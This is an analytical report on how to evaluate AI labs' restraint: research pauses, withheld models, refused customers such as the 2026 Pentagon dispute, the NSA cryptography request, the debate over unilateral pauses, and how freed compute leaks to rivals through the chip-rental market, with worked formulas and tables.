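Zhang and colleagues' estimates also suggest that closed labs have strong reasons to compete. Suppose several labs each have 27 per cent of the market. A lab that moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead would rise to 46 per cent, while one that fell behind by the same amount would drop to 14 per cent. A stronger rival reduces the gain from a small improvement, which could discourage investment, but a lab would still gain from a large jump. They conclude that a lab would rather leap ahead or fall behind than stay level.

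Release dates are weak evidence that rivals speed up. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic could not have trained it in that time, so K3 changed the release date at most. Some commentators think American labs hold finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence that they do.

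Zhang and colleagues identified 30 frontier releases between early 2024 and May 2026, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's. The other labs' 22 releases were about five weeks apart on average, so random timing would produce a median of three or four weeks. This suggests that labs respond to one another. But eight releases is a very small sample, and new chips or an industry conference could also make several labs release at once. Most of the rivals' models may have been closed, so the pattern can't show that open weights made labs release sooner.

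Rivals have moved both toward and away from open weights. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS open-weight models in August 2025, which Taboga sees as part of the American response to DeepSeek. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

There is stronger evidence for the concern about careless users than for either claim about the race, because testers can directly measure what a model does once its safeguards are removed. How much a release adds to that danger depends on what people could already download. The first open-weight model that can build a working cyberattack gives attackers a new capability, while the tenth equally capable one gives them little beyond a lower price. That tenth model could still have a large effect on competition by taking customers from closed labs and affecting how fast they race.

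## Measure what a pause or a withheld model changes

When a lab holds something back, the evaluator has to find out who else can supply it and how soon. The answer depends on whether the lab stops capability research, withholds a finished model from general release, or refuses a particular customer or use.

| What the lab gives up | Who can take it up | How fast | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Rivals, who can reach the next level of ability first | The time the nearest rival needs to catch up | Rivals' research compute; the date a rival passes the lab's best model |
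| General release of a finished model | Other labs, whose existing models customers can use while rivals build an equal one | Minutes for customers to switch, months for an equal model | The first public model that does as well on the dangerous task |
| A customer or use | Any rival that accepts the customer's terms | Hours to agree, longer to install | New contracts, their wording and the use made of them |

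During a research pause, the next model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it. If a developer instead trains the model and withholds it, someone could still steal or misuse it, and the developer can use it to build its successor.

### How far a pause delays the frontier

Suppose lab A is two months ahead of lab B and pauses for three months. B reaches the next level of capability two months after A would have, so the world gets it two months late, not three. If B slows down too, the delay is longer:

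delay at the frontier = A's pause, or A's lead plus B's slowdown, whichever is shorter

| A's pause | A's lead | B's slowdown | Delay at the frontier | Share of the pause lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | None | 1 month | 0% |
| 3 months | 2 months | None | 2 months | 33% |
| 3 months | None | None | None | 100% |
| 3 months | None | 3 months | 3 months | 0% |

The formula measures time but not risk, so if B is the less careful lab, two extra months may not make up for B arriving first. In Gan's model, which does include risk, one lab that almost stops its research achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

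Anthropic has since provided a small real case. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive disclosed in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to the reasons quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and no incident had forced the delay.

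Anthropic's public lead at that point was close to zero. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) noted ten days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's unreleased models were no further ahead, the delay could not hold back the frontier unless rivals slowed down too.

The delay also left the rest of Anthropic's research running. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project is also the source of some of Gan's inputs.

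Another of Anthropic's steps has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Doing so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays accumulate because the wait recurs with every new model. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these delay estimates are medians from wide distributions, and those for the law rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

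*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the company's delay. This runs against the common worry that investors would punish a lab for any restraint. It is weak evidence about a real pause, though, because the delay was short and the essay announcing it also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

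### Refusing a customer: the Pentagon

The clearest case of one lab taking another's customer came in February 2026. The US defence department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the previous summer. It then asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary ordered officials to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that night.

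Displacement of the contract was almost immediate, but it is much less clear whether the two uses that Anthropic had refused were also displaced. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Within days, after public criticism, it added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted any lawful use. Counting contracts would put leakage near 100 per cent, but the relevant number is how often the military now does the two things Anthropic objected to, and that is classified.

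The effect on rivals' terms is also mixed. OpenAI's amendment moved its wording closer to Anthropic's position, and it probably would not have come so soon without the dispute. But every other supplier also saw the government punish a company that refused. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could code the military-use clauses of all four companies before February 2026 and at each later renewal. If rivals' clauses weaken at renewal, the punishment may have influenced them more than the refusal did.

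Axios reported another outcome, Claude's rise to the top of Apple's App Store chart. The new users were not the customer Anthropic had turned away, and they matter to the evaluation mainly as a reward for refusing. A chart position reflects downloads over a short period, so to measure that reward an evaluator would need to know how many of the new users were still using Claude months later and how many had given up a rival's app.

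### What followed Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected defenders in April 2026, is a good model to trace because other companies have since released models with similar cyber abilities. These are the main events that followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro |
| June–July | US export controls force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks |
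| June–July | OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-5.6 and splits it into restricted tiers |
| 17 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a paid service |
| September | Testers report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has similar cyber abilities |

A comparable model that anyone could download therefore came out about five months after the restriction. If all the harmful use then moved to GLM-5.3 and did the same damage, leakage over the first year would be 7/12, or 58 per cent.

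That calculation assumes rivals would have caught up in September even if the model had been generally released in April. A general release might have helped them catch up sooner, because they could have trained on the model's answers. In that case, the restriction may have gained more than five months. The evaluator could look for signs of this by comparing how quickly rivals matched restricted and released models.

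Fortune (2026) attributes OpenAI's restricted tiers to officials' finding that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that led to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic. The government was therefore a common shock to both labs, and the similarity of their restrictions isn't enough to show that OpenAI imitated Anthropic. Anthropic may still have had an influence by showing that a lab could release a model to defenders alone, but we can't tell from release dates whether it did.

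Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from using it. Axios reported in November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

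Suppose a lab withholds a model and uses it to do research twice as fast. Misuse by customers falls, but the next, more dangerous model arrives sooner. Fewer public releases could therefore coincide with a faster race. An evaluator needs to know how much research the withheld model does. Anthropic's 14-day wait postpones that research.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. But the labs had told the agency that they could plausibly break encryption with more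 compute, according to Axios reporting relayed by Constantin (2026), *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*.

In a joint reply on 5 December, the two labs announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop attacks. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) adds that they will not publish their methods and will move their own systems to other encryption by mid-2027. The public evidence so far shows the labs withholding a result, and an evaluator cannot assume that research stopped. Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

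If the flaws have always existed, other people can find them. The request covered two labs, but not Google, the Chinese developers or any university mathematics department. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

Withholding the findings helps only if defenders replace the weak encryption before somebody else finds the flaws. Suppose open-weight models trail the labs' models in cryptography by the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for cybersecurity, and that the labs' models gained this ability in December 2026. Others could then repeat the findings in June or July 2027, just as OpenAI and Anthropic finish moving their own systems. Banks and governments may take longer. The cybersecurity lag might not carry over to mathematics, and the starting date is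 a guess, but the example shows the need to estimate both when others could find the flaws and when defenders will finish replacing the encryption. Useful indicators include the share of internet traffic that has moved to new encryption and independent papers that come close to the same results.

Secret requests also make other measures harder to evaluate. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", and Constantin reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If OpenAI releases nothing in January 2027, an evaluator might attribute this to Anthropic's pretraining delay when an official had actually blocked a launch.

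### The dispute over stopping alone

All these cases concern limited restraint. In the autumn of 2026 a dispute broke out over whether a careful lab should go further and stop, whatever its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander called this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argued against it in *Against SURA*. Under his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, careful companies and countries must stop even if they expect others to race on. Alexander also includes in SURA the demand that worried employees resign.

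Alexander would prefer a global pause that everyone agrees to, but thinks it will probably not happen. The fallback, Plan C, needs careful labs to be ahead, so a lab that stopped today would have no lead left to use. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful labs widen their lead, agree to pause together just before AI becomes superintelligent and dangerous, and use the lead to work on safety. They release their model at the last moment before less careful labs catch up.

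Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a lab can pause temporarily. In Irving's version, a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has halted its frontier training runs, or those runs and all its capability research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If other labs do not pause in response, it resumes training.

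Some illustrative numbers show how much this changes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined that things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Suppose also that they go well 95 per cent of the time if everyone pauses, and 78 per cent if Anthropic pauses, nobody follows and it resumes with a smaller lead. Let p be the chance that others follow. Pausing beats racing when:

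- permanent stop: 95p + 60(1 − p) > 80, so p must exceed 57 per cent
- conditional pause: 95p + 78(1 − p) > 80, so p must exceed 12 per cent

A conditional pause can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. The argument's weakness is that p may be lower for a conditional pause than for a permanent stop. Rivals who know when a pause will end can wait, whereas a permanent stop might shock governments into acting. Irving's plan is still the better choice in this example unless the condition makes rivals far less likely to follow.

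The two sides also disagree about how large the lead is. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that labs need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it needs one. The public scores in November support CA23's estimate. A lab with a lead of a few weeks gives up little by pausing, but its pause also does little good if no other lab joins it.

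The lead over Chinese developers is longer. In the comments on Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, StanislavKrym notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, has a score on Epoch's index that GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded on 23 April, six months earlier. Raschka measured a two-month gap on another index when the weights came out. Abu Baker argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could pause together for a month without handing China the lead. Either estimate supports this if all three take part.

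People also disagree about what a lab could do with the time. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier essay, argues that alignment research needs capable models to study, and points out that the field produced mostly theory and toy experiments before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this point about 2023 in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, and would therefore need an agreement with China.

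Proposals differ on whether to pause or coordinate first. Mowshowitz says Alexander thinks calls for a unilateral pause harm even the chances of an agreed one. Lifland's group wants to pause first, then negotiate, and resume only if talks fail. The pause is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. People inside the labs have mostly asked for coordination first. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

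Amodei's September plan begins with a step that one lab can take alone, which is giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to that step, and then called for common limits among companies in democratic countries and for talks with authoritarian governments. In November Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers pacing to a pause that labs later abandon from a worse position, but complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so an evaluator can't yet say whether a lab is doing it.

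Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's warning that Plan C may hold most of the chances of success, but doubts that moderate versions of SURA hurt Plan C. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that a careful lab at the front draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but believes that Anthropic's good influence outweighs this.

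Buterin's objection is mainly moral. A company that accelerates because it trusts itself more than its rivals is following a rule that its rivals can follow too, and if they all do, everyone accelerates. Alexander replied with comparisons, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes. Opposing war does not mean asking Ukraine to surrender, and opposing nuclear weapons does not mean that one country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with a safety company that starts to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's. No measurement can decide which comparison is right, but several of the other disagreements are open to evidence:

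| Disagreement | Empirical? | Observation that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the careful labs' lead? | Yes | Dates on which each lab's internal models first reached the same scores |
| Would rivals follow a pause? | Yes | Their research compute before and after one, checked by outsiders |
| Is the extra time useful? | Yes | Whether Anthropic meets security and alignment targets set before its delay ends |
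| Does a careful leader speed up the others? | Yes, but hard to test | Rivals' research plans before and after it takes the lead |
| Does stopping alone help or hurt an agreement? | Yes, but perhaps only once | Whether governments and labs that opposed a pause change their position |
| May a lab build something that could kill everyone if others would build it anyway? | No | None |

Lifland and Alexander could agree on every row of the table except the last two and still recommend different things, because they disagree about how likely a deal with China is.

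### A measurement plan for a conditional pause

Irving recognises that a conditional pause requires a company to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which companies rarely do. A lab could make this easier by deciding, before it stops, what evidence would lead it to resume.

**A pausing lab should first show that the pause is real.** A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An outsider can't rule this out from a statement. The lab should publish, or show to evaluators, its planned training runs, its total compute for capability research and the number of staff on that work, before and during the pause. If total research compute stays the same, the lab has only rearranged its work.

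**Choose indicators that a rival can't cheaply fake.** A rival can gain a lead by pretending to pause while it races in secret, so the plan should fix in advance how much each kind of response counts:

| What the rival does | Does it count as following? |
|---|---|
| Praises the pause or promises to consider one | No, because talk costs nothing |
| Postpones a release | No, because it may be using the model internally |
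| Delays pretraining but keeps the same research compute | No, because it may have moved to another stage of training |
| Cuts research compute well below its earlier plan, as evaluators confirm | Yes |
| Stops after an accident of its own | Yes for deciding whether to resume, but not as evidence of influence |

The last row raises two questions, whether a rival has stopped and will stay stopped, and why it stopped. A lab needs to answer the first to decide whether to stay paused, and both to evaluate the pause. The commenter who supplied the 80 and 60 per cent figures also thought that OpenAI had slowed about as much as Anthropic that autumn, because of its own safety problems. If so, anyone who compared the two labs' training dates could mistake OpenAI's slowdown for a response to Anthropic's.

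Lab A can learn much more about whether lab B will follow from some indicators than from others. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will follow. B would postpone a release 90 per cent of the time if it followed, but also 50 per cent of the time if it didn't, because releases often slip. A postponement should therefore raise A's estimate only to 31 per cent. If evaluators instead confirm a deep cut in B's research compute, which would happen 90 per cent of the time if B followed and 5 per cent otherwise, the estimate should rise to 82 per cent. And if B learns that A relies on postponed releases, it can postpone one whether or not it follows, so A will learn nothing from the postponement.

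The waiting period should be long enough for a rival to decide, act and have its action verified, but short enough that the lab loses no more of its lead than it can accept. Release dates are much too slow a measure for this. If a rival releases frontier models at random, once every ten weeks on average, the chance of seeing no release in a given six weeks is 55 per cent even if nothing has changed. The period would have to be about 30 weeks long for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

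Checks inside the rival are faster only if the evaluators are already there. METR's staff needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, nearly twice as long as the pretraining delay. So both labs should admit evaluators and agree on the measurements before anyone pauses. Amodei calls this access the key step in verifying any pacing commitment. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with new evaluators, whom Mowshowitz describes in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded". OpenAI may have been following the example of Anthropic's September commitment, but in the meantime it had committed to outside checks under the White House Accord.

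If the evidence is still ambiguous when the pause period ends, the lab should resume by default, because otherwise a rival can keep it waiting with half-measures. If a rival's response is verified, the lab should extend the pause by a short, fixed period at a time, with a new check before each extension. *Coordinated Pausing* instead proposes that a developer pause when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are then told and pause related work, and all resume when they reach set safety thresholds. This gives rivals their own reason to stop, and a reason to resume that doesn't depend on guessing one another's intentions. A conditional pause could use the same thresholds for any extension.

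If the wait is a few weeks, the plan needs to watch only the labs within a few weeks of the frontier, currently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If all three stop, it also has to watch Moonshot and Z.ai, because the three labs' joint lead then limits how long they can wait. The labs also need a lawful way to exchange the evidence. Amodei warns that some useful ways for companies to coordinate are legally difficult and need government support, so a government or the evaluators might have to collect the figures and announce only whether each lab has met the rule.

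If no other lab follows the pause, the lab that paused should publish how much of its lead it lost, which indicators moved and what it achieved during the pause. The result would still be the first direct observation of how frontier labs respond when one of them stops, and the next decision could use it to estimate p instead of assuming a value. If rivals doubted that the pause was real, one failure should lower that estimate only a little.

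## Trace the effect through the compute market

A lab that pauses training needs fewer chips. If it stops renting some of them, their owners will look for other customers, possibly including the lab's rivals. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how much of the freed capacity other customers rent, and who they are.

### How much other buyers take up

When the price of compute falls by 1 per cent, other buyers increase their use by e_D per cent and suppliers offer e_S per cent less. Let Q be all the compute in use and s the other buyers' share of it. If one lab gives up a small amount q, the price falls by some fraction x until the market clears. Other buyers take e_D × x × sQ more, suppliers offer e_S × x × Q less, and the two changes add up to q:

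q = (e_D s + e_S) × xQ

Leakage is the amount that other buyers take, divided by q:

leakage = e_D s / (e_S + e_D s)

Suppose a lab with a quarter of the market gives up chips equal to 1 per cent of all compute. Then s is 0.75, and we assume e_D is 1.

| Supply elasticity (e_S) | Fall in price | Extra use by others | Cut in supply | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1.33% | 1.00% of all compute | None | 100% |
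| 0.5 | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.40% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 27% |

With fixed supply, leakage is 100 per cent even if other buyers care little about price, because the price keeps falling until somebody rents the chips. When supply can adjust, leakage depends heavily on e_D. At e_S = 0.5, lowering e_D from 1 to 0.3 cuts leakage from 60 to 31 per cent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in early 2026, which would favour the lower figure. However, this is a judgement by a firm that helps arrange chip rentals, not an estimate of e_D.

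The result is leakage of compute, not of risk. If a lab stops frontier research on 100,000 chips and other buyers take 60,000 of them but use only 20,000 for frontier research, then 60 per cent of the compute has leaked but only 20 per cent of the research. The other 40,000 chips might generate videos or answer customers' questions.

### Why short pauses leak more

Supply is nearly fixed in any one month because the data centres already exist and their owners earn more by renting chips cheaply than by leaving them idle. Over several years, lower rents lead suppliers to order fewer chips and build fewer data centres, so e_S rises and leakage falls. Suppliers have no reason to change their plans for a six-week pause, but they might for a permanent commitment.

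Buyers also adjust over time, which pushes leakage back up. A company needs months to design a product that uses more compute. If both elasticities are 2 in the long run, leakage is 43 per cent instead of 27.

Prices don't always move quickly enough to balance supply and demand. SemiAnalysis found that providers rarely change prices for *on-demand* chips, which customers rent without a long contract. In a shortage, the next company in the queue takes the freed chips at the old price, so leakage can be 100 per cent with no visible price effect. In a glut, the same chips may sit unused until the owner cuts the price.

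### When freed chips don't reach the market

The formula assumes that the lab gives up chips that other buyers can rent. A lab that pauses a training run may instead use the chips to serve customers. Leakage through the rental market is then zero, and could be negative if the lab wins customers from rivals and leaves them with less money for compute. But if the lab would otherwise have rented more chips to serve those customers, other buyers can now rent those extra chips, and the formula applies to that amount. The same reasoning applies to chips that the lab moves to safety research.

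Long contracts can delay leakage. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts and have renewed contracts on older chips that would otherwise have returned to the market. Anthropic alone made $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months (The Information, *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*). If a lab pauses for a year and its contract prevents it from passing on its chips for the first six months, leakage over the year is at most 50 per cent. The lab keeps paying the chips' owner during those months, so the owner has little reason to build less.

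Not every contract has this effect. SemiAnalysis had heard of companies splitting up their rented clusters and subletting them. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI startups quietly doing something similar.

Chips designed for one firm's software have fewer possible users. If the lab buys 75 per cent of such chips and others buy 25, leakage at e_S = 0.5 and e_D = 1 falls from 60 to 33 per cent. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that the company trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Of these, a rival could probably use the Nvidia chips soonest. Specialised chips limit leakage less in the long run, because a factory that receives fewer orders for one design can make another.

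If electricity is the limit, leakage stays high for longer. Suppliers can't respond to demand by adding chips they have no power to run, so e_S stays near zero until new power arrives. A lab that cancels a data centre may free its grid connection for the next company in line. Private power plants can ease this limit. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to dedicate to data centres, enough for 65 per cent of American homes. If developers carry out these plans, supply could become much more elastic in a few years. Until then, a dedicated plant powers only one site, so another lab can use that power only by taking over the site.

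### What rental prices show

Rents rose for most of the year to November 2026, then some began to fall:

| Period | What customers rent | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 – March 2026 | Nvidia H100, one-year contract | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour (+38%) |
| May – November 2026 | Nvidia B200, short-term | +28% |
| May – November 2026 | Nvidia B200, 12-month contract | +22% |
| May – November 2026 | Nvidia B200, 24-month contract | +14% |
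| From 1 October 2026 | Four Nvidia models from the cloud company Nebius, on demand | +17% to +21% |
| By 30 November 2026 | SpaceX's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) | $15.50 to about $11 (−29%) |

The H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis, and the B200 figures come from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported the October increase, and *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported the November cut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus in the last weeks of November. The B200 could still cost more than in May because its price had already risen so much.

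Short-term B200 prices rose twice as much as two-year prices, which suggests that buyers expected supply to catch up. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a larger gap between contracts of different lengths. Customers paid about $40 million per megawatt per year for three- to six-month contracts, but $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. Part of that gap may reflect when companies signed the contracts and what the contracts included, and buyers may also pay extra for the freedom to leave.

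None of these figures is an elasticity estimate, because supply and demand both changed. An evaluator also cannot use the price of AI services as a substitute for the price of compute. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents and the price of AI tokens moved in opposite directions in 2026. Better software can make tokens cheaper while chips become more expensive.

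### Who took over a lab's chips

The best-documented transfer began in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that makes Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres, and that the site's mix of chip generations made it hard to use for Grok. Training moved to Colossus II, and Anthropic expected access to the freed chips within a month.

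This shows how fast a direct competitor can take up capacity, but not all of it counts as displacement. SpaceX was not using many of the chips well, so the transfer probably increased the amount of useful AI work. Anthropic said the deal helped it raise customers' usage limits, including doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans. The deal could also affect research, because serving customers from Colossus 1 could free Anthropic's other chips for training.

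Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). That is about $8,400 per chip per month, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's original terms of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. The chips and the terms differ, so neither deal alone shows the market price.

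SpaceX might also take its chips back. Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told American securities regulators in a letter that, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make finding a replacement sound easy.

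If Anthropic paused and gave up these chips, they might therefore go to Grok without reaching the rental market. High rents, however, encourage SpaceX to rent out compute instead of using it for its own AI. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money this way and has sidelined some of its own AI projects. A pause that lowered rents would weaken that incentive and could bring SpaceX back into the AI race.

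The contracts limit how soon this could happen. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived. Either company can first give 90 days' notice to end one agreement in January 2027 and the other in March. If a pause began in December, neither agreement could end before April unless the two companies renegotiated.

Parekh reported on 30 November that Anthropic was returning chips. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay the same day, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the delay freed the chips. Weaker demand or cheaper capacity elsewhere could also explain the return. SpaceX's price cut suggests that redeploying chips may be harder than the company told regulators in June, at least at the old price.

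### What cheaper compute does to safety

Freed chips make compute cheaper for the remaining labs, which doesn't necessarily make those labs more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety level is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a level of 4 means an 80 per cent chance. In the main version of the model, a disaster at any lab costs every lab the prize and imposes a further loss. The two outputs are:

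performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A and B are constants. Doubling both uses of compute multiplies the safety level by 2^(α − θβ). For two identical labs with α and β at 0.5 and safety levels of 4, the result depends on θ:

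| θ | Each lab's safety level after doubling | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | Rises from 64% to 68% |
| 1 | 4.0 | Stays at 64% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | Falls from 64% to 59% |

Labs in the full model also choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it, but the rule is the same. Among identical labs, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and improves it if θ is smaller. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources per firm depends instead on market size. Nobody can yet choose between the two conditions with confidence. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew, but the result may not apply to preventing a catastrophe.

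The effect also depends on which lab gets the cheap compute. A small subsidy to one lab can reduce safety by intensifying the race, but a large enough one brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. If labs also gain from better AI for its own sake, the subsidised lab might keep pushing performance even without serious rivals.

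A large subsidy to the more careful lab can therefore help where a small one does not, but the more careful lab isn't always the right recipient. Suppose that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Subsidising a lab that thinks safety is hard to achieve is then better than subsidising a rival that thinks it is far easier. When their views are closer, subsidising the rival may do more good. The careful lab's advantage can push a careless rival to neglect safety further, and the careful lab may not be able to offset the added risk.

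Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them. They also assumed that no lab enters or leaves the race, whereas cheap chips freed by a pause might attract a new competitor. The model still gives evaluators a reason to record who gets the freed chips and on what terms, because renting them all to one careful lab at a steep discount could have the opposite effect to a small price cut for everyone.

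### Estimate who gains when capacity becomes available

An evaluator can learn about the likely effects of a future pause by studying cancelled contracts and delayed data centres. A cancellation frees chips for other companies. A delay can leave them with fewer, because the lab that expected the new capacity may outbid them for existing chips. The best events to study have causes unrelated to demand for AI, such as a fire or a faulty electrical transformer. SpaceX's technical trouble at Colossus 1 comes close to meeting this condition. Anthropic's return of chips in November is a poor case because rents were already under pressure and, as Parekh notes, new curbs on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad might have freed capacity at the same time.

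For each event, the evaluator should record how many megawatts became available and who rented them next. The next tenant is not always the company that gains capacity. If OpenAI rents a cancelled cluster instead of one it had planned to rent from another provider, Google may get the second cluster. The evaluator should therefore compare each company's total capacity with what it would have had without the event.

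Suppose ten cancellations free 1,000 megawatts. Six months later, other frontier labs have 450 megawatts more than their earlier schedules implied, and all other companies have 300 more. In similar periods without cancellations, the two groups exceeded their schedules by 100 and 50 megawatts. The cancellations therefore added 350 megawatts at other frontier labs and 250 at other companies, so compute leakage is 60 per cent, including 35 percentage points to frontier labs. The remaining 400 megawatts either sat idle or replaced capacity that suppliers would otherwise have added, and data on idle chips could be used to estimate how much did each.

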